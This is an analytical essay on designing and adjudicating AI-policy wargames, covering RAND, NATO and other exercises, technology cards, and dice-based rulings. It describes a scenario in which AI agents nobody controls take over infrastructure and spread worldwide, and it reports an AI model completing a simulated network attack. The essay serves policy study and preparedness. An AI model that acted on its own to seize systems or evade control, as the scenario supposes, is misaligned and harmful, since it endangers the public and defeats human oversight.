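Robot Insurgency opens with a huge cyberattack that takes over vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems for water and power, and 26 people die in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. The players don't know who is responsible, and in all four runs they spent time trying to work it out because the response depended on the answer.

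| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| An AI that nobody controls | Work with China quickly to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for China's close cooperation in the same week. The players wanted a way to trace the attack quickly. They also asked whether more attacks were coming, which systems were most at risk, and whether the government could shut down some of them without shutting down all. Many of these questions concern the country's infrastructure more than the AI, and officials could start answering them now.

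In the second turn, set a week later, players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking control of factories, and nobody knew why. Players now wanted to understand the agents' motives and learn how to communicate with them. In two of the runs, they also disagreed about whether to encourage citizens to destroy dangerous machines, since people might wreck equipment the country needed.

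Every group looked for ways to attack the agents. Suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. In most games, an umpire would have to decide whether such a weapon worked. In RAND's exercises, the notetaker only records that players wanted a means of counterattack. Players can therefore suggest ideas the designers never thought of without disrupting play, but RAND's list of desired capabilities may include some that nobody could build.

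In Viral Uplift, the breakthrough has already produced a biological threat. Somebody accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, which causes a pandemic, and several governments and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants.

These players had to accept that AI could generate a dangerous virus, but they argued about whether AI was a "force multiplier" for biological threats, making existing dangers worse, or a "game changer". The scenario left this open because the existence of the virus doesn't show whether skilled people could have made it without AI. The answer affects policy, since restricting AI models makes most sense if weapon-makers need them. Players also debated whether it would be better to focus on the people likely to misuse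 the models.

The players' highest priority was better surveillance for new diseases, with early warning of outbreaks. Such a system would detect a dangerous virus whether or not an AI had designed it, so they could support it without settling their argument about AI.

### Claims that nobody could check

Players in Robot Insurgency also looked for responses that would make sense whoever was behind the attack. These "no-regret" responses, as Smith and colleagues call them, include strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that the attacker may have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. This approach seems sensible under uncertainty, although isolating a data centre by mistake would still harm everyone who uses it.

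All the players in Two Moonshots had the same briefing, but they had to fall back on their own beliefs about AGI. How urgently they wanted to act depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a decisive advantage wanted to bypass the government's usual procedures. Those who were more worried about AI safety were willing to give up some advantage over China in return for an understanding with it.

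The players also wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself. Girven lists credible technical verification among the common themes of the six runs. RAND's report on the economic games recommends that governments evaluate advanced AI themselves instead of relying on what laboratories tell them.

But a check would not necessarily have ended the argument. If a player thinks the company's claim has a 30 per cent chance of being true, and a quick government test is right 80 per cent of the time, a positive result raises that chance to 63 per cent and a negative one lowers it to about 10. The players would still have to decide whether 63 per cent was enough to justify emergency measures. They would also need to agree on a definition of AGI, or they could accept the same result and still disagree about whether the company had built it.

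### How far the premise decides the findings

In both Robot Insurgency and Cyber Surprise, players face major cyberattacks without initially knowing who is responsible. After players learned in Robot Insurgency's second briefing that the attackers were AI agents nobody controls, every group wanted international cooperation, including with China, and a private channel to Beijing for this kind of emergency. In Cyber Surprise, where China owns the powerful AI and the attacker remains unknown, many players wanted to sabotage China's system.

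The designers' choice of who had the AI probably explains most of this difference. Different people played the two scenarios, which weakens the comparison, but the first turn of Robot Insurgency supports this explanation, because players were ready to treat the attack as an act of war if China had launched it. Neither scenario can therefore show whether an AI crisis would bring the two countries together or drive them apart.

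The premise also affects how hopeless the situation looks. Many players in Robot Insurgency thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far, but the designers had chosen the extent of that spread. The designers also set the game 12 to 18 months ahead and told players to assume that technology and known vulnerabilities had otherwise hardly changed. This keeps the briefing short, but it gives the attacker a much better AI and leaves the defenders with today's tools. Some players in every run argued that defending against AI would require AI, which they largely lacked under the premise.

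Other findings hardly depend on the assumed capability. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games in which China runs an influence campaign that exploits American anger about AI safety and lost jobs, and then physically attacks AI infrastructure. The danger doesn't come from a new AI breakthrough. Players again struggled to identify the attacker in time. Much like the report on Robot Insurgency, this report recommends faster attribution, closer work with AI developers and prepared playbooks.

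The US government may lack these things, but the method also makes such findings likely. RAND asks its notetakers to look for useful capabilities and playbooks, including ones that players only imply, so almost any crisis will produce a list. RAND could check this by giving players a good plan at the start and seeing whether they still ask for another. It intends to try something similar. Smith and colleagues say future groups may be able to trace the attack quickly or may receive prepared playbooks to criticise.

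### What a fixed premise saves and what it leaves out

The breakthrough has already happened when the exercise begins, so players spend the two hours on policy instead of arguing about its odds. The short session also makes it easier to recruit busy people. All 11 players in the fourth run of Robot Insurgency were current or former government officials, including three who had been principals.

Every group also starts from nearly the same breakthrough, whereas in Intelligence Rising a few dice rolls can leave two groups discussing completely different technologies. The runs are still only roughly comparable, because RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between them and the players differed. Only 6 of the 39 players in the first three runs had worked in government. If the fourth group behaved differently, either the players or the revised scenario could be the reason.

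Four runs are also a small sample. Even if only half of all possible groups would ask for a private channel to Beijing, all four would do so about 6 per cent of the time.

The most important thing the exercises leave out is how likely the breakthrough is. Suppose a secure communications network costs $10 billion and would prevent $500 billion of damage in a crisis like Robot Insurgency. It is worth building if the chance of such a crisis is above 2 per cent. The exercise can help officials understand why they would want the network, but they need another source to estimate that chance.

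Players also can't prevent the breakthrough or bring it forward. In Two Moonshots they can recommend more money for American laboratories, but nobody works out whether the money helps. In Robot Insurgency, the agents have spread by the second turn even if the players advised a shutdown in the first. By contrast, players in the AI Futures Project's exercise can at least slow research down. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a separate game that covers both the development and use of AGI.

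Because the second briefing is written beforehand, players don't face the consequences of their own advice either. A player who recommends sabotaging LING MAO never has to deal with China's retaliation. Players' willingness to escalate in Cyber Surprise would be more worrying if they had still been willing after a retaliatory attack on an American city's power supply.

RAND makes fairly modest claims about what the exercises show. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues say their list contains only capabilities that came up in the sessions, and they need many more runs of a scenario before they can judge which policies are best. For its later economic games, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and reviewed the results for accuracy. This makes a large series of games manageable, but readers can't see how much disagreement the summaries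 left out.

RAND could test how much the premise of Robot Insurgency matters by keeping the first turn unchanged and preparing three versions of the second, in which the attacker turns out to be China, a terrorist group or an uncontrolled AI. More runs of the same scenario would not show this. Randomly assigning four groups to each version would take 12 sessions, or 24 hours of play.

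## Cyber, space and new weapons technology in military wargames

RAND's Day After AGI exercises start from one breakthrough that the designers chose. Defence planners usually have a long list of technologies that might matter and must decide which to fund. Two military games handle this differently. NATO's Disruptive Technology Assessment Game gives players imaginary systems that already work and examines how these change a military plan. In Hedgemony, a RAND board game, players pay for better forces, and dice partly determine the results.

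### Technology on cards

In the NATO game, experts think of systems that emerging technologies might make possible and describe each one on an "Idea of Systems" card. Players use the cards in a military problem, and analysts judge how much difference the cards make.

A card has to contain enough for somebody to plan with. In a game about AI, one might look like this, with invented details:

| Part of the card | Example |
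|---|---|
| System | An AI agent that finds and repairs software flaws |
| Effect | Repairs half the flaws in a ministry's network within a day |
| Needs | Access to the source code and a small data centre |
| Limits | Can't repair old industrial equipment, and one repair in fifty breaks something |
| Likely countermeasure | Tampering with the repairs before they reach the network |

A team that holds this card has the system. The card lists no date, price or chance of success, so players can spend their time working out how to use the system or defeat it.

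Experts check the cards before the game. In October 2010, scientists and members of the Canadian Forces spent two days in Ottawa writing cards for Canada's version of the game. They brainstormed systems that might give Canadian forces an advantage, then looked for weaknesses as an opponent would ("red-teaming"). They produced 47 cards for testing in wargames the following January, according to *2010 Methodology for Assessing Disruptions (MAD) Game Part 1, December 2012* (2012). In the wargames, military staff decide which cards are relevant and how disruptive each system could be.

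Experts who check cards months ahead have far more time than an umpire in the middle of a turn. But the experts in Ottawa were checking ideas from their own workshop, and scientists may judge technologies they work on too favorably. An AI game could avoid this by sending each card to a researcher at a different laboratory and asking which line is most likely to be wrong.

*Concept Development Assessment Games*, a set of slides about a sister game, describes a session in which a Blue team plays the home side and a Red team plays the adversary. Each team includes military staff, who know what an operation requires, and technical experts, who know what a system can do. The teams plan for scripted scenarios using the cards. A board then leads a confrontation between the two sides and a discussion, and analysts collect data for evaluation.

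The Nordic countries have run a series of these games. *Emerging technology concepts and defence planning in the Nordic countries* reports that the analysts chose the 11 cards with the highest overall impact in play and further assessed the systems on them. This is a sensible way to shorten the list, because studying every idea in depth would take years.

A card's impact in play doesn't include the chance that anybody will build the system. If one card changes the outcome in 8 games out of 10 but has a 5 per cent chance of becoming real by 2035, its overall chance of mattering is about 4 per cent. For a card that changes the outcome in 3 games out of 10 and has a 60 per cent chance of becoming real, the figure is 18 per cent. A ministry that funded research by impact alone would choose the first card, even though the second is more likely to matter.

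The analysts also learn little about cards that nobody plays. If a team picked four of the 47 cards at random in each of ten planning sessions, about 19 cards would never come up. Real teams don't pick at random, which probably makes the problem worse. Players in similar Dutch games had trouble letting go of their current way of thinking, so they may pass over the strangest systems, which are the most important to test in a game about disruption. The organisers could deal some of the cards instead of letting teams choose them all.

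### Buying better forces in Hedgemony

The wargame Hedgemony puts its players in the position of the US defence secretary. Only the secretary looks at the whole defence budget, while many Pentagon staff concentrate on one part of it, such as force size or modernisation, RAND's Spirtas told The Washington Times (2020). The game's board divides the world into US military commands, such as the Indo-Pacific Command, and dice rolls add uncertainty.

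In RAND's *Hedgemony* (2020), according to the game's official page, players represent the United States and its main partners and competitors. Each player has military forces with a defined capacity (how much they can do) and defined capabilities (what they can do), along with a limited pool of resources that the game renews periodically. Players first outline a strategy and then fund it from this pool, so resources spent on modernising forces aren't available to keep current forces ready to fight.

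A much simpler rule with invented numbers shows this trade-off. A country has four naval squadrons of quality 2, giving it a strength of 8 (4 × 2). Its rival has a strength of 12. Each turn the country has 6 units of money, which can buy one new squadron, pay for research into quality 3, or upgrade all four squadrons once that research is complete. In a battle, the player rolls a ten-sided die, adds the country's strength, subtracts the rival's, and wins on 6 or more. Equal strength gives the player a 50 per cent chance of winning, and each extra point adds 10 percentage points.

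| After turn | Strength if the country only buys squadrons | Chance of winning | Strength if it researches, upgrades, then buys a squadron | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30% | 8 | 10% |
| 2 | 12 | 50% | 12 | 50% |
| 3 | 14 | 70% | 15 | 80% |

Research leaves the country weaker after the first turn but gives it a stronger navy by the third, so a rival who learns about the research has a reason to attack early. Students at the Marine Corps War College played Hedgemony for two days in the 2021 academic year. An exercise like this suits them because, as future commanders, they will have to argue about the same choice.

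Under the simple rule, chance affects only the battle. Research always succeeds, as in Civilization, and always adds one level of quality. That is reasonable for a better radar but not for the AI agent on the card above, which would make a rival's hacking tools useless without making the country's squadrons any stronger. Raising the squadrons' quality can't represent that effect. A designer could combine the two methods by having players pay for a chance to draw a card. The card would determine what the technology does, and the price and odds would limit how often players get it.

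### Why cyber and space attacks fit tables badly

A table of battle results works because the umpire knows roughly what each side has and a second attack resembles the first, but neither is usually true of a cyberattack.

On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite internet modems in Ukraine and other parts of Europe. They got in through a misconfigured remote-access system on the ground and used the network's own management tools to overwrite the modems' memory, leaving the satellite unharmed. In a wargame held a month earlier, an umpire ruling on an order to "cut Ukraine's satellite communications" would have needed to know about that configuration mistake, because the strength of Russia's hackers or the quality of the satellite would have been a poor guide to the outcome.

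Attackers may also be able to use a method only once, because the victim and everyone else who uses the same software can repair the flaw after an attack. Access can disappear even if the attacker does nothing, as it did in RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise. If the owner has a 20 per cent chance of closing the hole each turn, an attacker who waits three turns has only a 51 per cent chance of still having access. Players should therefore feel some pressure to use their access before they lose it. A table that gives the same odds of success every turn removes that pressure, because the method of attack never stops working.

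The public record is too incomplete to show how often attacks succeed. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts and succeed in 30. The victims publicly report ten of the successes, which caused visible damage, and only one of the failures. Someone who counted the public cases would find ten successes in 11 attempts and put a 91 per cent chance in the table, about three times the true figure. Governments may know more about their own operations, but a game for people without security clearances can't use that knowledge.

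Engineers can calculate whether a missile can reach a satellite. It is harder to predict whether the satellite's owner will recognise a quieter attack, such as jamming its signals or blinding its sensors for a few minutes, because a fault can look the same. Teams in CNAS's Taiwan game faced this doubt about a chip factory, and a satellite is harder to check because nobody can inspect it in person.

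Destroying a satellite can also harm the attacker, because the debris threatens the attacker's own satellites. When China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in a 2007 test, it left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. A rule that only marks the target as destroyed leaves out this risk. A designer could add a debris counter that rises with every physical attack and gives every team's satellites in similar orbits a growing chance of damage each turn. Like the shared risk counter in the Civilization V modification, it would make one team's actions a risk to all teams.

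### How umpires can respond

One answer is to require preparation in earlier turns. To attack a power grid in turn 3, a player might have to gain access in turn 1 and keep it through turn 2. If gaining access works half the time, keeping it works 80 per cent of the time and the attack itself works 70 per cent of the time, the whole operation works 28 per cent of the time. An umpire who used only the last figure would make success two and a half times as likely. Spreading the operation over three turns also lets the defender discover the intruder in turn 2 and decide whether to remove or watch them.

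In Intelligence Rising, teams build up cyber power in advance but can use it against any target. China's player, who used 7 points against Alphabet, could have used them against the US government instead, without having broken into either beforehand. Tying each unit of access to a named target would be more realistic, and would make players choose targets before they know whom they will need to attack.

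George Mason University's *Game Rules Kaliningrad 2018* (2018) has one separate rule for covert actions, which include cyberattacks, spying, sabotage and secret agreements. Players normally argue for their actions in front of everyone. For a covert action, a team tells the other teams that it is taking one, but gives its argument to the facilitator in writing. The facilitator rolls a die, with a bonus or penalty depending on the circumstances, and doesn't tell the other teams the argument or the result.

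The rules allow secret arguments only about specific events or capabilities, so a team can't write "we hack the enemy" and decide later what it meant. Under the rules, teams should also limit covert actions, because too many can spoil the game. This warning also applies to games about AI, in which theft of model weights and secret research could easily take up most of a turn. If everything important happens in secret, the players have little left to discuss with one another.

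If teams have to announce that they are taking a covert action, the announcement can reveal who was responsible. For example, if Russia's team announces one and Poland loses power the next turn, the other teams will assume Russia caused the outage. To hide which team acted, the facilitator could have every team hand in a slip each turn, with most of the slips blank.

The facilitator can also roll separately for whether an attack succeeds and whether it is discovered. In a combined roll, failure usually means that the defender catches the attacker. With two rolls, a failed attack may go unnoticed, and a successful one may leave evidence that identifies the attacker. The defender may also notice the attack but blame someone else, which probably matters most in a crisis.

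Umpires can also rule on an attack's effect without naming the method. For example, a player orders an attack on a port's container-tracking system to delay shipments for a week, and states how much risk of discovery is acceptable. The umpire then announces that the port has lost track of its containers for three days. Because nobody has to explain how the attack was done, the game keeps moving and officials can take part without revealing anything they know about real methods. Orders in CNAS's Taiwan game worked in much the same way.

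Leaving out the method of an attack makes it harder for the defender to respond well. A team that hears only that the port has stopped working can't tell whether to replace the software, arrest an employee or disconnect a supplier. The umpire could tell the defender the general type of attack after a turn of investigation. Leaving out the method also hides bad reasoning, because an umpire who never has to say how an attack would work may approve attacks that wouldn't work.

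### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

A designer might look for the missing odds in tests of how well AI systems can hack. The UK AI Security Institute reported that one AI model finished a simulated 32-step attack on a network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10. The designer could easily enter the second figure in a table of results as "AI cyberattack: 60 per cent".

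Ten attempts per version are too few to establish on their own that the later version is better. By the usual 95 per cent standard, six successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent, and three in ten with 7 to 65 per cent, so the ranges overlap heavily. If the versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, luck would produce a gap at least this large 37 per cent of the time. The testers would need more than 90 attempts to know the success rate to within about 10 percentage points.

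The main problem is that nobody defends the simulated network, and more attempts at the same exercise would not solve it. Even a small chance of a defender detecting and stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps would greatly change the result. The table is based on the assumptions that this chance is the same at every step and that the AI would otherwise succeed 60 per cent of the time.

| Chance that the defender stops the attack at each step | Chance that the attack succeeds |
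|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 3% | 23% |
| 5% | 12% |

A designer who doesn't know whether the detection rate is 1 or 5 per cent therefore doesn't know whether to write 43 or 12 in the table. Real defenders would also do better at some steps than at others.

All ten attempts also used the same network design, so they show only how much the AI's performance varies on that network. A ministry with old computers and a bank with a large security team need different entries. The single figure also gives no credit for unfinished attempts, though an attacker who completes 25 of the 32 steps may already have reached files worth stealing.

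The results are still useful to a designer because they show that an AI can carry out a long attack from beginning to end, at least when nobody is trying to stop it. That is enough to justify a technology card for such a system. The umpire could then run the game twice, giving the attack a 10 per cent chance of success against a well-defended target the first time and a 60 per cent chance the second. If the players make the same decisions both times, the uncertainty about the odds doesn't matter for the exercise. If their decisions differ, the organisers know that the odds are what they most need to research.

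### Technologies that don't exist yet

The designer of a game set ten years ahead has no test results to consult, because the AI systems in it don't exist yet. *Utopia or Oblivion?*, by Gartenstein-Ross and Urban, gives advice on designing such games, based on a game of the same name. Valens Global, a wargame design company, ran that game online for Canada's Department of National Defence and Johns Hopkins University in March and April 2021.

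The teams included the US State Department, Canada's foreign ministry, Mexico, the United Nations and Google. In each turn a team could take three actions of any kind and conduct two negotiations, but players couldn't dictate an action's result. They could order an airstrike on a terrorist compound, for example, but the referees decided whether it killed the leader. Teams learned what had happened from imitation news reports and tweets, some of them misleading, and from intelligence memos that only one team received.

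These memos document a case in which preparation brought results. The Canadian team chose to vet and develop a secret informant, which brought it new intelligence a turn later. Later in the game, the team advised sharing intelligence with the United States, which used it to stop an assassination.

The first three turns took place in 2026, and the last two in 2036. Gartenstein-Ross and Urban wanted players to face the long-term results of their decisions. Most wargames avoid this by covering only weeks or months. The jump also forced the referees to decide ten years of technological progress at once. In 2026 the American team proposed a climate plan that a member of the Canadian team privately called "half-baked". By 2036 it had funded geoengineering that, along with other measures, dealt with many of the effects of climate change. Google's team had invested in AI and quantum computing, and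 by the end of the game Google was running part of a new state with Puerto Rico.

Both outcomes gave players plenty to think about, but the account gives no rule or odds for either. A referee who lets every promising technology succeed during a long jump is being optimistic. A technology with a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year has a 65 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, and the chance that four such technologies all arrive is only 18 per cent. The referees could roll for each technology separately during the break between turns, when nobody is waiting for the result, and build the later world from the results.

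Gartenstein-Ross and Urban recommend that designers study current trends and talk to experts before inventing anything. In their example, the designers of a game about electric power don't know which materials batteries require, so its players never face the shortages and environmental damage that make the subject difficult. An AI game whose designers don't know what a training run requires would have the same weakness.

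They also recommend hard science fiction, which tries to stay consistent with known science, and biographies of people who drove or responded to great change. Experts tend to extend present trends, but Gartenstein-Ross and Urban think a game about the future should look slightly ridiculous at first. For the same reason, they want designers to include "weak signals", early signs of change that haven't yet become trends, alongside the large, obvious trends.

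How much of this material belongs in a game depends on the game's purpose. Gartenstein-Ross and Urban compare two schools of thought about the future. Edward Cornish wanted planners to estimate how likely different scenarios are, so a game in his tradition might need low-, medium- and high-probability versions of the same development. Jim Dator wanted to break people's habit of assuming the future will be like the present, and he did not rate any scenario as more likely than another. A designer following Dator can put a strange technology into the game without defending its probability, but shouldn't use the result to argue for a budget.

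Referees have to improvise more in open-ended games, and Gartenstein-Ross and Urban acknowledge that the referees' biases affect the results. They think people pay too much attention to how a game ends. In their experience, endings vary widely between runs, while some of the dilemmas and institutional constraints that teams encounter are much more consistent. This is plausible, but their only evidence is their own games, which the same company wrote and refereed.

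Running a game several times would help to test the claim, and they recommend it to see how small changes affect the outcome. They also advise organisers to keep the teams' written discussions and to record every idea that surprised the referees. For a game about AI, organisers could use that record to write the next set of technology cards, which experts could check before play.

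## Judging a breakthrough the designers did not foresee

In NATO's technology game, experts check each imagined system months before anyone plays with it, but an umpire who hears a new idea mid-session has a minute or two to judge it. Suppose that during a six-month turn in the imagined game, Cedar announces its method for training with a tenth of the usual compute, and the other players wait for a ruling.

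### How much progress a tenfold saving represents

Researchers often measure progress in algorithms by how much less compute a laboratory needs each year to reach the same level of capability. If that requirement falls by a factor of $g$ every year, a tenfold saving represents

$$12\times\frac{\ln 10}{\ln g}$$

months of ordinary progress. Published values of $g$ run from about 3 to about 60.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Ordinary gain in a six-month turn | Progress that a tenfold saving represents |
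|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.4 times | 15 months |
| 60 times | 7.7 times | Just under 7 months |

At the lowest rate, Cedar is claiming four turns of progress in one, which is a large capability jump. At the highest rate, it is claiming only slightly more than one turn of progress, and the umpire could allow it without much thought.

The estimates differ so widely mainly because they measure different things. Some compare the compute used to train an old model with the compute needed to match it today. The compute needed falls quickly, partly because developers can distil a small new model from a larger one, and the estimate then leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Other estimates measure how much new algorithms improve the biggest training runs, where gains are usually smaller.

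The estimate also depends on which stages of training researchers include. Cedar's saving represents 30 months of progress at the rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the first stage, but 12 months at the rate they cite for the whole process. The choice of test also affects the estimate. If developers train a model on problems like those in a benchmark, its score rises without any general improvement in the algorithm, but the rise still appears in the estimate as a saving in compute.

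The umpire should therefore ask Cedar what it can do with a tenth of the compute. Using that little to match last year's model would be fairly ordinary, but using it to train the next leading model would be extraordinary, and the threefold rate seems the better standard for judging that claim. The umpire also has to decide whether the claimed tenfold gain includes the ordinary gain for the turn. If it does, and the rivals make their usual progress, Cedar ends the turn with algorithms about six times as efficient as theirs, rather than ten times.

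### Five possible rulings

The quickest ruling is to refuse the breakthrough. An umpire who refuses can at least give an in-game reason, such as "your researchers find that the saving disappears in larger runs". Cedar's player then learns something about the method rather than that the rules forbid new ideas.

The umpire can also grant part of the claim. Half the progress of a tenfold saving is a saving of about 3.2 times, the square root of ten, if progress continues at a steady yearly rate. A fivefold saving would be 70 per cent of the progress. At the threefold yearly rate, granting half gives Cedar two turns of progress instead of four.

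Another option is to set a low chance of success and roll. Repeated attempts make success much more likely. With a 10 per cent chance per attempt, a team that makes the same claim every turn for eight turns has a 57 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If five teams try it every turn, at least one succeeds in 41 per cent of turns. An attempt should therefore require resources, such as two research groups and a fifth of the team's chips for the turn.

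The roll can allow partial or mixed results. *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* (Mouat, 2025), by a major who commands the British military's wargaming school, distinguishes several kinds of success and failure, including "unfortunate success" and "disaster". On a ten-sided die, Cedar might get no saving on 1 to 5, a twofold saving on 6 to 8 and a threefold saving on 9. On a 10, it would get the full tenfold saving, but a rival would find out how the method works.

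A fourth ruling is to grant the method privately until somebody replicates it. The umpire rolls in secret to decide whether the method is real, then tells Cedar only its test results. Suppose the method has a 10 per cent chance of being real, and a small test succeeds 90 per cent of the time if it is real and 30 per cent of the time if it isn't. After one success, the chance that the method is real is only 25 per cent. Success in a larger test that gives a false success just 10 per cent of the time would raise this to 75 per cent, but that test takes another turn and more chips. Cedar has to decide whether to run it or announce the method now, and Birch has a turn to steal a method that may not work.

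Finally, the umpire can add the method to the tree for everyone. This is fair to the other teams, but it removes most of Cedar's reward. It also changes the game more than the other rulings. Every team can now do ten times as much training with the same chips, so the race speeds up and the teams with the most chips stay ahead. A treaty that limits each country to 100 units of chips would permit training that used to take 1,000.

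The private ruling is probably the best of the five for a policy exercise because it makes players act before they know whether a breakthrough is real, though it gives the facilitator another secret to track. A roll with a cost attached is easier in a short teaching game.

### Questions for the player

An umpire can set better odds after asking a few questions that an expert in AI training would ask.

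| Question | Answer that should raise the odds | Answer that should lower them |
|---|---|---|
| How does the method save compute? | It removes a step that uses most of the compute | "Our AI discovered it" |
| What had to exist first? | Cedar finished a related project two turns ago | It needs a tool that no team has built |
| What has Cedar put into it? | Four research groups and a third of its chips | Nothing beyond the announcement |
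| How long until it is useful? | A small test this turn and a full training run next turn | It works everywhere at once |
| What can other people see? | A trained model that they can test | Only Cedar's own figures |

Simple arithmetic can show that an answer to the first question is weak. If the method improves only a step that uses 80 per cent of the compute, it can cut the total by at most a factor of five, even if that step then needs no compute at all. A tenfold cut would require removing 90 per cent of the total.

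Only some of these questions come from published practice. Matrix games already require players to give reasons why an action should work, and technology trees specify what had to come first. The questions about inputs, time and visible evidence are suggestions for games about AI. When somebody calls an outcome "definite" or "impossible", Mouat recommends that the umpire ask for a percentage. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a paper on AI umpires, repeats advice from a 2004 study of how wargames go wrong, which recommends recording the major assumptions behind each ruling. For Cedar's claim, the record might read "assumes that the saving holds in large runs". If a later ruling assumes the opposite, the players can point to the contradiction.

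The questions take time, so Cedar's player should answer them in writing when submitting the order. This also discourages players from making such claims every turn.

### Two disputed results from September 2026

An umpire can have good evidence and still face a difficult decision, as people judging real AI systems did in September 2026. OpenAI's leading model, GPT-6 Astra, received two very different scores on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well an AI works out how unfamiliar environments behave. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent in the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in a second set-up that used features designed by OpenAI for managing the information the model works with.

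Both scores are genuine. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other companies' models, because every model gets the same set-up. The higher score is a better guide to what OpenAI can do with its own tools. In a game where a team moves up a level when it scores 90 per cent, the umpire's choice of set-up decides whether OpenAI's player moves up.

Cedar's figure could depend on its set-up in the same way. Suppose a training run used 100 units of compute with the old method and uses 10 with the new one, but Cedar also needs 40 units for each model to find the right settings by experiment. The reduction is tenfold if the umpire counts only the final run and twofold if the umpire includes the experiments. The umpire should count compute the same way for every laboratory when ranking them.

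The other dispute was about credit. Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). A group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

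An umpire would have to decide separately whether the enzyme system is a real discovery and how much of it to credit to AI. The system could be real whoever deserves the credit, and a team could then use it. How strongly the discovery shows that AI can speed up research depends on how much the Copenhagen group had already worked out. An umpire who credited Claude with all of it might raise Anthropic's progress multiplier too far. If Cedar's method similarly builds on four years of work at a university, Alder could try to hire the people who did that work, and the method would be harder to keep secret.

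### Settling the claim by argument

In a matrix game, the umpire turns the arguments for and against Cedar's method into odds, and a die roll determines the outcome. The Canadian website OpAnalytics describes a version in which players may give only their three best reasons.

Cedar might say that much of its training data taught the model nothing new, that it put four research groups on the problem, and that it has already trained a small model this way. Alder might answer that earlier savings disappeared in larger runs, that nobody else has reported anything similar, and that Cedar has too few chips to have tested the method properly. A player with no technical training can follow this exchange, and it reveals the important assumptions in a few minutes.

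Converting the arguments into odds is harder. In the exercise that Epstein studied, the player states a chance of success, which sets the number that a 20-sided die must reach. Each reason in favour adds 1 to the roll and each reason against subtracts 1, up to a total of 3 either way. Resources can also change the roll.

If Cedar claims a 30 per cent chance and the reasons on both sides balance, it needs a 15 or more and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. If it claims 60 per cent for the same method and gives three reasons that nobody answers, it needs a 6 or more and succeeds 75 per cent of the time. Confidence and unanswered reasons have more than doubled its chance of success. In the nine games that Epstein examined, players followed a script and claimed an average chance of 58.5 per cent. The rule gave them an average chance of 74.3 per cent, because the bonuses outweighed the penalties.

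Umpires who weigh arguments by judgment can also favour a good speaker. Dstl's *Beyond the Matrix* (2023), a presentation by the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, warns that matrix games reward people who speak clearly and argue confidently in front of a group. The most senior or most expert person can crowd out other views. Dstl uses matrix games often and bases these warnings on games its staff have designed, played and watched. It does not report how often a persuasive player won with a bad argument.

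The danger seems greatest for technical claims. If the only person who understands AI training plays for Cedar, the other teams' objections will be weak. If that person plays for Alder, Cedar may propose a sound method and fail because nobody on its team can defend it. Some rules also let an action succeed without a roll when nobody objects, so Cedar would get its tenfold saving if the other players were too confused to object.

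According to University XP, a website about learning through games, the umpire needs expertise in the subject to keep the scenario realistic. Bringing in several experts causes other difficulties. The forum that Burns and colleagues record included a talk subtitled "SME-on-SME Violence in War Games" (SME means subject-matter expert).

Secret estimates reduce the advantage of a strong speaker. Epstein describes a procedure that Mouat recommends for high-level policy games. Each participant chooses a probability alone, then all reveal their choices at once. In groups of fewer than about twenty, the umpire uses the median, so that one extreme answer has little effect. If five people answer 10, 10, 30, 70 and 90 per cent, the median is 30 and the average is 42. The umpire also records the spread, because wide disagreement is also a finding.

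The Game Crafter's *MaGCK Deck 1* is a set of cards for this purpose, with values of 0, 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100 per cent. The gap between 0 and 10 matters for claims like Cedar's. Somebody who thinks a tenfold saving in six months has a 2 per cent chance must choose either 0, which calls it impossible, or 10, which is five times their estimate. Players can avoid this by writing a number on a slip of paper.

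Dstl warns that collecting estimates from the whole group can reinforce groupthink. Revealing the cards together stops people from copying each other's numbers, but the speech they have all just heard may still sway them. The umpire could collect estimates before and after the debate. If the median rises from 10 to 50 per cent and nobody has mentioned a new fact, the speaker's skill probably explains much of the rise.

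Dstl has also designed a more rigid alternative called Contested. Players still have a wide choice of actions, with a long list to guide them, and a booklet gives each action's possible effects and chances of success. Experts reviewed these outcomes beforehand, and the designers tested them in play. The booklet makes rulings more consistent between games, but it has no entry for a claim that nobody foresaw. A designer could add a general entry for "an unexpected research result", with the odds depending on how many months of ordinary progress the player claims.

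### Language models as umpires

Human umpires have little time to do any of this, which is why the player complained about hurried rulings in The Endgame and the AI Futures Project's exercise. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* adds that players of The Endgame couldn't easily tell what the game master would allow, such as whether a team could simply build chip factories in the Texas desert. The game master would have had about 45 seconds per action if the 40 or so players formed 13 teams, each team took one action in each of the three rounds, and rulings took a third of the 90 minutes.

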